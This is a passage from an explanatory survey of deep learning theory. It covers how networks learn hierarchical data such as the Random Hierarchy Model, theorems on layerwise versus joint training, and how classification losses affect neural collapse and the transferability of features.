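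In a simplified setting, gradient descent can detect how often each group of symbols occurs with each class. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer that sees only the first group of symbols, with a separate input for each possible group. They set all the hidden weights to 1 and took a single gradient step, which changes each hidden unit's response to a group by an amount that depends only on how often that group occurred with each class, compared with an even spread. With enough examples, synonyms therefore produce the same response. The analysis covers one step on one part of the input, and the claim that full training repeats this level by level rests on experiments.

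Ordinary training also uses more data than necessary. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained one layer at a time and explicitly clustered similar representations after each step, they needed only about √n_c · m^L examples, or some 1,450 in the three-level case.

### Measuring whether layers ignore synonyms

If deep networks solve the task in this way, swapping synonyms in the input should stop affecting their hidden layers. Cagnetta and colleagues defined the synonym sensitivity of layer k to swaps at level l as

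S(k, l) = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² / average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²

Here f_k(x) is layer k's representation of the input x, x′ is x with every level-l group replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated input. A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the representation as much as switching to an unrelated input. A value of 0 means that swapping synonyms doesn't change the representation at all.

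As the training set grew, the second layer's sensitivity to swapping the lowest-level synonyms fell towards zero along an S-shaped curve. Curves for different grammars overlapped when plotted against the number of examples divided by n_c · m^L. With three levels and eight symbols, sensitivity to level-l swaps disappeared from layer l + 1 onwards. It disappeared for all levels at about the same training set size, where the test error also dropped, as expected if the lowest level is the bottleneck.

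The invariance starts at the second layer because one linear step usually can't produce it. A weighted sum would have to satisfy 56 equations with only 16 weights to give the same value to all eight ways of writing a symbol, for each of eight symbols.

Each layer in these networks receives input only from the layer before it, so once a layer represents two inputs identically, no later layer can distinguish them. Low synonym sensitivity is therefore stronger evidence than a linear probe could give. The measurements support the claim that these networks build high-level features by merging equivalent groups of simpler ones. However, the measurements require a known grammar, and nobody has a complete list of synonyms for photographs.

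### A hierarchy without correlations

Cagnetta and colleagues also chose rules that made every group of symbols equally common in every class, so counting could no longer identify synonyms. The data were as hierarchical as before, and the convolutional networks still matched the tree. But test error stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly with alphabets of more than two symbols. The smallest case, with two classes, two symbols and two rules each, is the parity problem.

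As with the staircase, a hierarchy helps gradient descent only if its simpler parts already carry some information about the answer. With two symbols, there are three ways to divide the four possible pairs into two equal groups, and one of them is XOR, where neither symbol alone is correlated with the group. But *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) showed that the share of such rules vanishes as the alphabet grows, so random rules in this model nearly always provide the needed information. Whether natural images and text behave like typical random grammars is a separate empirical question.

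### How well do real images and text fit the model?

Cagnetta and colleagues roughly compared their formula with results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels (L) and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature (m), the formula gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what a modern image network needs. The test is weak because they picked plausible values for m and L instead of measuring them, and the range is wide enough to fit many outcomes.

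The original model also makes assumptions that no photograph or sentence satisfies. Its tree always has the same shape, its symbols have exact positions, its rules are used equally often, and no string has two readings. Later work has relaxed these assumptions one or two at a time.

In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) let the positions vary by placing each symbol somewhere within a small patch of otherwise blank positions. If each symbol has s₀ blanks, convolutional networks need about (s₀ + 1)² times as many examples as they do without blanks, whatever the number of levels. The networks learned to ignore small shifts and synonyms at the same training set size. This could explain why, on CIFAR-10, networks that respond less to slight deformations of a picture also make fewer errors.

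Word frequencies roughly follow a power law called Zipf's law. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the rules at one level such frequencies, with the k-th most common rule having a probability proportional to k^−(1+a). The classification error then declined gradually instead of dropping suddenly at a particular number of examples, because the network learns common rules long before rare ones. The hierarchy sets the length of an initial plateau, after which the error falls as P^(−a/(1+a)), where P is the number of training examples. For a = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples.

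The fixed tree was a bigger simplification, because it gives the learner the grouping of symbols in advance. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) allows rules to produce either two or three symbols. The learner must work out where each group begins and ends, and the same stretch can have several readings, just as "complex houses" can be an adjective and a noun or a noun and a verb. The paper describes an algorithm that recovers the rules from correlations between the label and neighbouring symbols. The number of examples it needs still grows only as a power of the number of rules and symbols.

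Convolutional networks and transformers both followed this prediction in experiments with two and three levels. When the grammar was so ambiguous that whole strings fitted more than one label, the convolutional networks' loss approached the lowest value possible given that ambiguity. The idea that networks learn the same way as the algorithm remains a conjecture. The grammars still require every branch to have the same depth, while in English a clause can contain another clause of the same kind.

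### Looking for the hierarchy in real data

The result holds under weaker assumptions, but real data may still lack this structure. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of it using diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. They masked some of the words in a passage, had the model fill them in, and recorded which words had changed. In the Random Hierarchy Model, changing a hidden high-level symbol alters a whole block of visible symbols together. These blocks should be largest at an intermediate amount of noise, where the class becomes uncertain.

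In Wikipedia passages, correlated changes extended over seven or eight tokens when about 60% of the tokens were hidden, and over shorter distances when more or fewer were hidden. ImageNet photographs showed a similar peak, but it matched the theory only qualitatively. In a comparison model with long-range correlations but no hierarchy, the distance kept growing with the noise. The peak is therefore evidence of more than ordinary correlation between neighbours, but it rules out only that one alternative. The measurements also depend on what the trained diffusion models had learned about the data.

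Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, took a more direct approach and fitted tree-structured models to text, mostly simple synthetic stories. These models repeatedly merge neighbouring positions and learn from the text what each merged node should represent. They predicted the next token about as well as seems possible for stretches of up to about eight tokens, but deep transformers of the same size did better on longer stretches. Das and colleagues point out that poor optimisation of the tree models could explain the gap, so the result doesn't prove that longer text departs from a tree structure. Still, the evidence for such a structure is strongest at the scale of a phrase, and they call the relevance of hierarchical models to realistic text "underexplored".

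Part of the theory may work without assuming a tree. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. They used only these two statistics to predict how fast the loss of language models falls as the training data grow. The predictions closely matched models trained from scratch on two collections of text. So it can be possible to estimate how much data a network needs from the correlations in a text, even without knowing whether a hierarchy produced them.

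## What has been proved about training deep networks on hierarchical tasks?

Experiments on the Random Hierarchy Model suggest that deep networks learn a hierarchy one level at a time, but the supporting proof covers only a single gradient step on one group of symbols. Since 2020, theorists have proved that complete training procedures can learn several kinds of hierarchical task. To make the analysis manageable, each proof simplifies some part of ordinary training, such as the data, the loss or the order in which the layers learn.

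The theorems are also relevant to a practical disagreement over whether layerwise training, which finishes each layer before starting the next, is enough to learn a hierarchy. Some researchers think it is, while others think the later layers have to help train the earlier ones.

### Repairing lower layers from above

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue for training the layers together, using this target:

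x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + 0.1(x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + x3²)²

A network whose units square their inputs can build the target function in steps. Lower layers compute S = x1⁴ + 2x2⁴, and a later layer adds x3² to S and squares the total. If we first train only the lower layers, which can express polynomials up to degree 4, the best polynomial they can learn is usually not S. The last term of the target, 0.1(S + x3²)², expands to 0.1S² + 0.2S·x3² + 0.1x3⁴, and a polynomial of degree 4 can match 0.1x3⁴ exactly and partly approximate the rest. Training therefore mixes x3 into the lower features, and might produce (x1² + √0.1·x3²)² + 2x2⁴. If we then freeze these layers, every later layer receives a feature contaminated by x3.

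If the lower layers stay trainable, the contamination fades, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call backward feature correction. As the upper layer learns the squared bracket, that term disappears from the remaining error, so what the lower layers still have to fit gets closer to S.

Their theorem covers targets that are themselves networks of L layers of squaring units, with shortcut connections between layers. The inputs are Gaussian or come from certain mixtures of Gaussians. Layer ℓ computes polynomials of degree 2^ℓ, and its contribution to the output is multiplied by a factor α_ℓ. A wider network of the same form can learn any such target to within error ε, and the number of examples and steps it needs is polynomial in 1/ε and the number of inputs d. Kernel methods, which can't reuse intermediate results, need at least d raised to a power proportional to 2^L.

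The theorem also says how good the hidden features are. If training the first ℓ layers brings the output error down to ε, the squared error in the features of an earlier layer j is at most about

(α_{ℓ+1}² + ε²) / α_j²

up to a rotation of the features. Suppose the contributions of layers 2, 3 and 4 have factors 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Training layer 2 alone leaves a squared error of about 0.01 in its features. Adding layer 3 reduces this to about 0.0001, and adding layer 4 leaves only the part due to ε. Other networks could fit the data equally well with quite different features, so the proof has to follow the path of training to show that it avoids them.

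The assumptions are restrictive. The depth can grow with d, but more slowly than ln ln d, which is only 2.6 for a million inputs. The factors α_ℓ must shrink quickly from layer to layer, a condition that Allen-Zhu and Li call the information gap. They defend it with results on CIFAR-10, where a network with two hidden layers classifies over 75% of the images correctly and going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point. These results show diminishing returns from depth, but not that the labels come from a function of this form. Allen-Zhu and Li also cite earlier experiments in which deep networks failed to learn hierarchical targets without such a gap.

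The algorithm adds layers to the trainable set in stages, keeps two linked copies of the weights, and uses a matrix decomposition to initialise one copy of each new layer. Allen-Zhu and Li describe it as almost ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and say they modified it only to simplify the analysis.

### Reducing the dimension at each stage

A polynomial bound does not determine how much data each additional layer saves. Dandi and colleagues calculated this for targets that reduce the number of variables in stages. The target takes d Gaussian inputs and computes d^ε weighted sums of them, where ε is now a number between 0 and 1. It applies a polynomial of degree k to each sum, takes a weighted sum of the results to get a single number h, and outputs g(h) for some function g.

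In one of their examples, ε is 1/2, k is 3 and g is the S-shaped function tanh. With d = 10,000, the target reduces 10,000 inputs to 100 features and then to one number. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their argument gives these requirements.

| Learner | With a million examples | To do better |
|---|---|---|
| kernel method | no better than guessing | 10⁸ examples for the quadratic part |
| network with two layers of weights | an approximation of degree 3 in the 100 features | 10¹² examples for the terms of degree 6 |
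| network with three layers of weights | the whole function | |

The figure of a million comes from counting unknowns. Finding the 100 features means estimating 100 × 10,000 weights, which is a million, and a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables has about 100³ coefficients, also a million. A kernel method never finds the features, so it has to fit polynomials in all 10,000 inputs. The two-layer network finds them but has no second hidden layer to compute h, so it must approximate tanh(h) by a polynomial in 100 variables. Once the three-layer network has h, it only has to fit a function of one variable, which takes few examples.

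Dandi and colleagues proved the three-layer result for a layerwise procedure. The procedure trains the first layer on fresh batches of data, keeping each unit's weight vector at length 1. It then resets the second layer and updates it with one large gradient step, adjusted for correlations between the features. Finally, it fits the output weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Without the adjustment for correlations, the second stage of the example would need about 10¹² training examples instead of a million.

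As with the staircase functions, the target must have a simple part that gradient descent can learn first. Here, g must correlate with h itself, which rules out parity-like targets such as the sign of h1·h2·h3. The theorem also excludes some higher-order components of g, including one that tanh has, but Dandi and colleagues regard this as a technical restriction. In simulations with the tanh target, they trained the three-layer network both layer by layer and in the ordinary way. The two methods performed similarly, and the features began to emerge at about d^1.5 examples with both.

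For deeper targets, the proof shows only that one stage can follow another if the earlier layers have already recovered their features perfectly. A proof for the whole sequence would also have to show that small errors in one layer don't ruin the next.

### Chaining single layers into a deep network

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model, a grammar whose fixed rules rewrite a class label into longer and longer strings. A network with one layer per level of the grammar can learn it from roughly m^L examples, where m is the number of ways to rewrite each symbol and L is the number of levels.

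Each layer has a fixed random part and a trainable matrix. The random part takes cosines and sines of random weighted sums of a group's representation, so groups with nearly identical representations get nearly identical outputs, and clearly different groups get nearly perpendicular ones. The matrix is trained to predict the label directly from the first group of symbols at that level, using squared error with a penalty on large weights. This is ridge regression again, so it is convex. Each layer is therefore a kernel method with an approximately Gaussian kernel, and its predictions are the inputs to the next layer. Training one layer at a time avoids the non-convex problem of training the whole network at once.

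The small grammar from the previous section shows why predicting the label produces useful features. The best prediction from a single pair of letters is the probability of each class given that pair, which is (1, 0) for ab and ca, (½, ½) for bb and ac, and (0, 1) for cb and ba. Synonyms therefore get the same output, which can stand for their hidden symbol. A layer that applies the same weights to every pair turns the string cabb into (1, 0) followed by (½, ½), which represents AB. The next layer can then learn that AB means class 1.

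Ren and colleagues call the general strategy shallow-to-deep chaining and give three conditions under which it should work:

- The label correlates with the low-level parts of the input. Otherwise the first layer has nothing to learn from while the layers above it are untrained. In the grammar, groups that are not synonyms must have sufficiently different class probabilities. Grammars with perfectly balanced rules, such as parity, fail this condition.
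- The signal is clean, meaning that a layer trained to predict the label doesn't absorb parts of the target that belong to higher levels. In the grammar, once we know which symbol a group stands for, its exact spelling says nothing more about the label, so there is nothing misleading to absorb.
- The features are identifiable, so that fitting the label also produces something the next layer can use. Class probabilities qualify because they are equal for synonyms and different for other groups.

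Allen-Zhu and Li's target lacks a clean signal because x3 leaks into the lower layers. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Whether the signal is clean depends partly on the learner, since a less powerful layer can absorb less of what it shouldn't.

Errors don't build up from layer to layer, because the accuracy a layer needs grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required of the layer above. The number of examples needed for level l is proportional to m^l. With three levels and m = 8, the lowest level needs 88% of the data, which fits the earlier experiments in which that level was the bottleneck.

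The theorem describes how the required number of training examples grows, but its numerical bound is very loose. Besides m^L, the bound contains the factor v²m²sL, where v is the alphabet size and s the number of symbols in a group. With v = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, this factor raises the requirement from 512 to about 12.6 million, before counting constants, logarithms and a factor for how distinct the groups are. That grammar has only 16.8 million strings, and about 4,096 examples were enough for the networks in the experiments. The network is also designed using the value of s, so its filters line up with the groups.

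The theorem proves that depth is enough to learn these grammars efficiently, but not that it is necessary, because the matching lower bound for shallow networks is still a conjecture.

### Giving the network labels for every level

Keeping the signal clean is almost trivial when the training data include the intermediate answers. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves what a network can learn from such data. Each example has many yes-or-no labels. The simplest are easy functions of the input, and each of the others is an easy function of simpler labels. "Easy" means that the sign of a polynomial of fixed low degree gives the answer. For a picture, the labels might progress from "this pixel is red" to "curved line" to "leaf". The learner sees all the labels but doesn't know which depend on which.

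Parity shows how much this helps. A tree of 31 XOR gates in five layers computes the parity of 32 bits. If each example comes with the output of every gate, not just the last, each label depends on only two bits or two simpler labels, so Daniely's theorem applies. Labeling every gate also works for any other circuit with a polynomial number of gates, however deep. According to Daniely, earlier guarantees covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute.

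In the residual network, each layer adds a correction to a running prediction. Each layer's hidden weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only its output weights, which is a convex problem. Layers not yet trained pass their input through unchanged. The number of examples and the network's size are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of labels, the size of the polynomials' coefficients and the inverse of the target error.

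The network needs many layers for each level of the hierarchy, because a prediction that is barely on the right side of zero is a poor input for the next level. In the proof, each new layer can sharpen the predictions by applying the function 1.5x − 0.5x³, which takes a prediction of 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.87 and then to 0.98. The theorem requires many more layers than this example suggests, at least 289 per level with 1,000 training examples, though Daniely says that the bounds are probably far from optimal.

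Daniely argues that people supply the labels for every level. Someone who can recognise a car can't write down how their brain does it, but can point out wheels, windows, dark areas and curves. These labels are hints about the intermediate steps of the brain's computation. Daniely suggests that the text and images people have put on the internet contain an enormous number of these hints, from very simple to very complex, and that this is partly why large models succeed.

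Daniely models the brain as a circuit with several layers of d gates each. Each hint is a majority vote among k randomly chosen gates in one layer, some with their sign flipped. The labels almost certainly form a hierarchy that the network can learn if each layer has more than about k²·d·ln N hints, where N is the number of possible inputs. This holds even if the final function would be infeasible to learn from its own label alone. For d = 100, k = 3 and all 2¹⁰⁰ binary inputs, the threshold is over 60,000 hints per layer for every training example.

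Real datasets usually give one label per example, and it is an open problem in this setting whether gradient training of networks can succeed with so little supervision. No one has shown that human labels behave like random votes, and Daniely lists testing real data for such a hierarchy as future work. Networks also don't always need the hints, since the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected developed detectors for snow and trees without any object labels.

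### Training every layer at once

The guarantees for the tanh-like targets, the grammar and the label hierarchies all depend on training one layer at a time. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) proves a guarantee for training all the layers together, on a task designed to resemble a picture with structure at several scales.

The input is a K-dimensional array of Gaussian numbers, with d entries along each side. The target function takes a weighted sum along one side, using the same d weights everywhere, and applies a smooth non-linear function to each result. It then does the same along the next side, with new weights, until one number is left. With K = 3 and d = 100, a million inputs become 10,000 numbers, then 100, then one, and the learner has to find only 300 weights.

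The trained network has the same structure as the target, and stochastic gradient descent updates all its layers at the same rate, using each example once. From a favourable start, it recovers the target's weights almost perfectly using about d^(K−1) examples (10,000 here), ignoring constants and logarithms. A random start is favourable with a probability that doesn't shrink as d grows.

Early in training, each layer's match with the true weights improves at a rate proportional to the product of the other layers' matches. These matches start small, so progress is slow, as in the network with three weights. Random initial weights give matches of about 1/√d, or 0.1 in the example, so with three layers the useful part of each layer's gradient is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

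Such a weak signal makes the choice of loss important. Bruna's training maximises the average product of the target f and the network's output f̂. Squared error contains this product too, but it has another term that depends on the network:

average of (f − f̂)² = average of f² − 2 × average of f·f̂ + average of f̂²

At the start, the gradient of the last term is about 1/√d, or 0.1, and contains no information about the target. It is much larger than the useful signal whenever there are more than two layers, so the guarantee doesn't extend to squared error.

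The proof also requires that no single true weight dominates its layer and that the non-linear function has a non-zero average slope, which again gives gradient descent a simple correlation to start from. Under further conditions, Bruna proves that small networks with one hidden layer can't approximate these targets well, so depth is necessary here as well as sufficient. For K = 4, however, gradient descent needs about d³ examples, while an algorithm based on matrix decompositions needs only about d².

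### Do the layers have to be trained together?

Allen-Zhu and Li think layerwise training is unlikely to learn the targets they study, while Dandi, Ren, Daniely and their colleagues prove that it learns theirs. These positions are compatible because Allen-Zhu and Li support their view with an example and experiments, not an impossibility proof. The lower bounds they proved are for kernel methods. Bruna shows that joint training can work, but not that it is necessary.

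The theorems suggest that how well training one layer at a time works depends on whether the signal is clean. The signal is clean in the Random Hierarchy Model, and there Cagnetta and colleagues needed fewer examples than with ordinary training when they trained one layer at a time and clustered the representations after each step.

The best evidence for photographs comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who used a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained the first nine convolutional layers as a separate network, then added the remaining layers and continued training with some of the first nine frozen.

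| Layers among the first nine that kept training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 69.8% |
| the last two | 72.3% |
| the last four | 76.2% |
| the last six | 78.6% |
| the last eight | 79.9% |
| all nine, trained with the rest from the start | 79.3% |

Freezing all nine layers lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, and recovering that accuracy required correcting features as far as eight layers back. Yet the corrections were small. On average, the weight vectors of these layers had a correlation of 0.965 with those from joint training, compared with 0.051 with their random starting values. The low correlation with the starting values also shows that this network was far from the lazy regime.

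We would expect this result if photographs lack a clean signal, but it could also occur because training a nine-layer network to name the class doesn't reward keeping information that only deeper layers could use. Freezing the network then prevents later training from recovering that information. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from backward feature correction, and it tests only one way of training layers separately. Other researchers attach a small extra network to each layer while training it, which lets later computation influence the layer's features. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count this as layerwise training, and they report that accuracy rises as the extra networks get deeper.

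The drop in accuracy seems to come from freezing the layers, not from the order in which they start training. When Allen-Zhu and Li added layers gradually but kept the earlier ones trainable, accuracy was almost the same as when they trained all the layers from the beginning. Daniely also expects joint training to be "likely superior", partly because a layer's features can be useful to the next layer long before its own loss stops falling, so waiting until then to train the next layer wastes data.

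### How far the theorems are from ordinary training

Every theorem's setting differs in several ways from ordinary classifier training, where all the weights start at random and change together, the loss is cross-entropy, each example has one label, and nobody knows the structure of the target.

| Result | Data | What training changes | Loss | What the learner gets in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
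| Allen-Zhu and Li | Gaussian inputs, deep quadratic target | layers join in stages and stay trainable | squared error, with a version for cross-entropy | the target's connections and layer factors, or a search over them |
| Dandi and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, target with shrinking dimension | three layers, one at a time | correlation with the target, then squared error | a training schedule designed for the target |
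| Ren and colleagues | strings from a random grammar | one matrix per layer, one layer at a time | squared error | the size of the groups and the number of levels |
| Daniely | inputs with a hierarchy of labels | output weights of each layer, one layer at a time | a specially designed convex loss | every label on every example |
| Bruna | Gaussian arrays with several scales | all layers together | correlation with the target | the target's exact structure and a favourable start |

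## How does the choice of classification loss change the features?

The theorems about hierarchical tasks use different losses, and Bruna's proof for multiscale inputs fails if we replace its loss with squared error. Someone training a classifier can choose among many reasonable losses, and may want to know whether the choice affects only the accuracy or also the features inside the network.

### From the loss to the last hidden layer

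Since a loss reaches the hidden layers only through the error signals at the output, we can compare losses by comparing these signals. The signal for cross-entropy, probability minus target, comes from writing the loss for a picture of class c in terms of the scores:

L = −s_c + ln(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to s_k is the predicted probability p_k, and the first term contributes −1 for the correct class, so

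∂L/∂s_k = p_k − t_k

where t_k is the target, 1 or 0. For squared error, written as ½ Σ (s_k − t_k)², the signal is s_k − t_k. The two formulas look alike but can give very different results. Suppose a network distinguishes only 7s, 1s and 4s, and gives a picture of a 7 the scores 4, 1 and 0.

| Loss | Signal for 7 | Signal for 1 | Signal for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | −0.064 | +0.047 | +0.017 |
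| label smoothing | +0.003 | +0.013 | −0.016 |
| sigmoid cross-entropy | −0.018 | +0.731 | +0.500 |
| squared error | +3 | +1 | 0 |

Gradient descent lowers a score with a positive signal and raises one with a negative signal. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores. Its signals are weak here because the network already classifies this picture well, but they keep widening the gap between the score for the 7 and the others, at a slower and slower rate. Squared error instead lowers the score for the 7, because that score is 4 and its target is 1.

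Label smoothing is cross-entropy with softer targets. Here it spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over the three classes, giving targets of 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The signals vanish once the correct score is ln 28 (about 3.3) above each of the others, so the gap no longer grows without limit. Sigmoid cross-entropy (also called binary cross-entropy) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A score of 0 then means a 50% chance that the picture is a 4, so training still pushes that score down strongly.

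Applying squared error to the probabilities instead of the scores makes training slower. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that, in a symmetric setting, the speed of learning is K/(K−1) · p(1−p) times the speed under cross-entropy, where p is the probability of the correct class. If all K classes start out equally likely, this factor is 1/K, so a task with 1,000 classes starts a thousand times more slowly than it would under cross-entropy. The experiments below avoid this by applying squared error to the scores. Even then, a result for one loss may not hold for the other. According to *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025), the two losses give matching training signals only when the predictions are close to the best possible, and ordinary language-model training stays far from that point.

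To follow the signal back one layer, let h be the last hidden representation and w_k the weight vector for class k, so that s_k = w_k·h + b_k. For cross-entropy, a step of gradient descent moves h in the direction

−∂L/∂h = Σ (t_k − p_k) w_k = Σ_{k≠c} p_k (w_c − w_k)

The second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1. For each wrong class, training moves the representation h away from that class's weight vector and towards the correct one, w_c, in proportion to the probability the wrong class receives. At the same time, w_c moves towards h. The representations of all pictures of a 7 therefore move towards the same vector, and the loss does not reward keeping a slanted 7 apart from an upright one.

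Below this layer, the backward pass uses the same formulas for every loss. Two losses that always produced the same signals would therefore train identical features from the same starting weights.

### Neural collapse

If training continues long after the network classifies every training picture correctly, this pull produces a very regular pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers with cross-entropy, using three designs and seven datasets. They called the pattern neural collapse and described it in four parts:

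- The last-layer representations of all training pictures in a class converge to one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and as far apart in angle as possible.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean.

With three classes, the means lie in a plane at 120° to each other, for example at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/2. With four classes they form a tetrahedron, and with C classes every cosine is −1/(C−1). This is the largest angle that can separate every pair equally. If C unit vectors are all separated by the same angle θ, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)·cos θ. Since this can't be negative, cos θ can't be below −1/(C−1).

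The formula for the pull on h shows why cross-entropy keeps this arrangement once it exists. In the three-class case, the two wrong classes a and b receive the same small probability q, and the three weight vectors sum to zero. The pull is then

q(w_c − w_a) + q(w_c − w_b) = q(2w_c − w_a − w_b) = 3q·w_c

which points straight along the class's own direction. The representation gets longer but doesn't turn. If one wrong class were closer than the other, it would receive a higher probability and push harder, so the angles would tend to even out.

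A drawback of the symmetry is that a husky's mean ends up as far from a wolf's as from a lorry's. The symmetry comes from the labels as much as from the loss, because such labels treat all classes as equally different. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained networks with squared error to predict continuous quantities, such as the speed and steering angle of a simulated car. The representations in the last several layers also collapsed, but onto a space with one dimension per target, and they kept the targets' pattern of variation instead of forming a symmetric figure. This happened only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

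### When is collapse the best solution?

Most explanations of neural collapse rely on the unconstrained features model. This model leaves out the images and all the earlier layers, and treats each last-layer representation as a list of numbers that training can set freely. The network's output is then a product of two adjustable matrices, the representations and the last-layer weights, so the problem resembles the two-weight network. The problem is non-convex, but theorists have proved for several losses that it has no bad local minima and that every global minimum shows neural collapse.

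Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that very deep networks can set their representations almost freely, which addresses critics' objection that real networks can't. Their theorem covers residual networks and transformers trained with weight decay and either cross-entropy or squared error. The best possible weights give approximately collapsed representations, and the distance from perfect collapse shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of blocks, ignoring logarithmic factors.

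The proof depends on the fact that splitting a transformation across many residual layers reduces the sum of squared weights. Suppose a one-dimensional network has to multiply its input by 2.7. A residual layer with weight w multiplies its input by 1 + w, so a single layer needs a weight of 1.7, whose square is about 2.9. A hundred layers can do the same with weights of 0.01 each, because 1.01¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7, and the sum of their squares is only 0.01. With enough layers, moving every training input to its ideal position adds almost nothing to the weight decay penalty, so only the last layer's weights and the representations still matter.

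This works for blocks with one weight matrix. If each block has two matrices in a row, as is usual in transformers, each layer multiplies by 1 + x², so x must be 0.1, and the total stays around 2 at any depth. Here the theorem requires weight decay in the earlier layers to weaken as depth grows. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset where collapse isn't optimal without that condition.

The theorem describes only the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, though, deeper networks did show more neural collapse. The theorem also assumes that classes are equally large and that each input has a single correct label. Text prediction violates the second assumption because most passages can continue in several ways, so Súkeník and colleagues don't expect neural collapse in language-model pretraining.

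### Collapse and accuracy on new pictures

Papyan and colleagues considered collapse beneficial. They compared test accuracy when training error first reached about zero with test accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of 21 combinations of network design and dataset, by a median of 0.35 percentage points. But it fell in the other three, which included two of the three ImageNet networks, a ResNet (65.4% to 64.5%) and a DenseNet (65.0% to 62.4%). Collapse and accuracy also both changed during training, but that isn't evidence that one caused the other.

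All four parts of neural collapse describe the training pictures. A network could map each training picture to its class mean and behave randomly on everything else. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the spread within classes separately for training and test pictures. The spread became very small for the training pictures in many of their networks but stayed substantial for the test pictures in all of them. When they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10, the test representations became tighter and the training representations looser, at least by the time training stopped. They concluded that collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon.

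They also explained how collapse could damage features for other tasks. Suppose the ten CIFAR-10 classes are merged into two groups of five, animals and objects, and a network is trained to tell the groups apart. If it maps every picture, including new ones, to one of two points, a classifier using those points can get at most 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because it can only guess one class per group.

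Real networks don't collapse this completely on new pictures, but Hui and colleagues found the same tendency in a similar experiment. They trained a network to tell apart two groups of four classes each, saved copies at different stages, and then retrained each copy on the eight separate classes. The copies that had collapsed more on the training set reached lower accuracy, even though every weight could change during retraining.

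### Nine losses on ImageNet

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) is the best-known comparison of how losses affect transfer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues tuned nine losses separately, then trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each. Some of the nine are standard cross-entropy plus a penalty or a change to the last layer.

They then tested the features on eight other image datasets, both by training a linear probe on the frozen network's last hidden representation and by fine-tuning all the weights on each dataset. The table shows the linear-probe result on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, and the average fine-tuning result over all eight datasets.

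| Loss | How it works | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | standard version | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 86.2% |
| label smoothing | softer targets | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 86.3% |
| sigmoid cross-entropy | one yes-or-no question per class | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 86.3% |
| dropout | randomly deletes last-layer activations during training | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 86.4% |
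| logit normalisation | rescales the list of scores to a fixed length | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 85.2% |
| extra weight decay | stronger penalty on the last layer's weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 86.4% |
| logit penalty | penalises large scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 86.2% |
| cosine softmax | scores use only the angle between h and w_k | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 85.1% |
| squared error | fixed target for each score | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 85.6% |

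Every alternative loss except squared error beat standard cross-entropy on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin, but standard cross-entropy produced the best frozen features for most of the other datasets. Cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher than standard cross-entropy on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on Cars. Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern with a different network design, Inception v3, and similar results when they transferred the features to chest X-rays.

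Full fine-tuning removed most of the difference. On Cars, networks trained with cosine softmax and with the standard loss both reached 91.3%. Cosine softmax still averaged 85.1% against 86.2% for the standard loss, mostly because of SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where it scored 56.9% against 63.4%.

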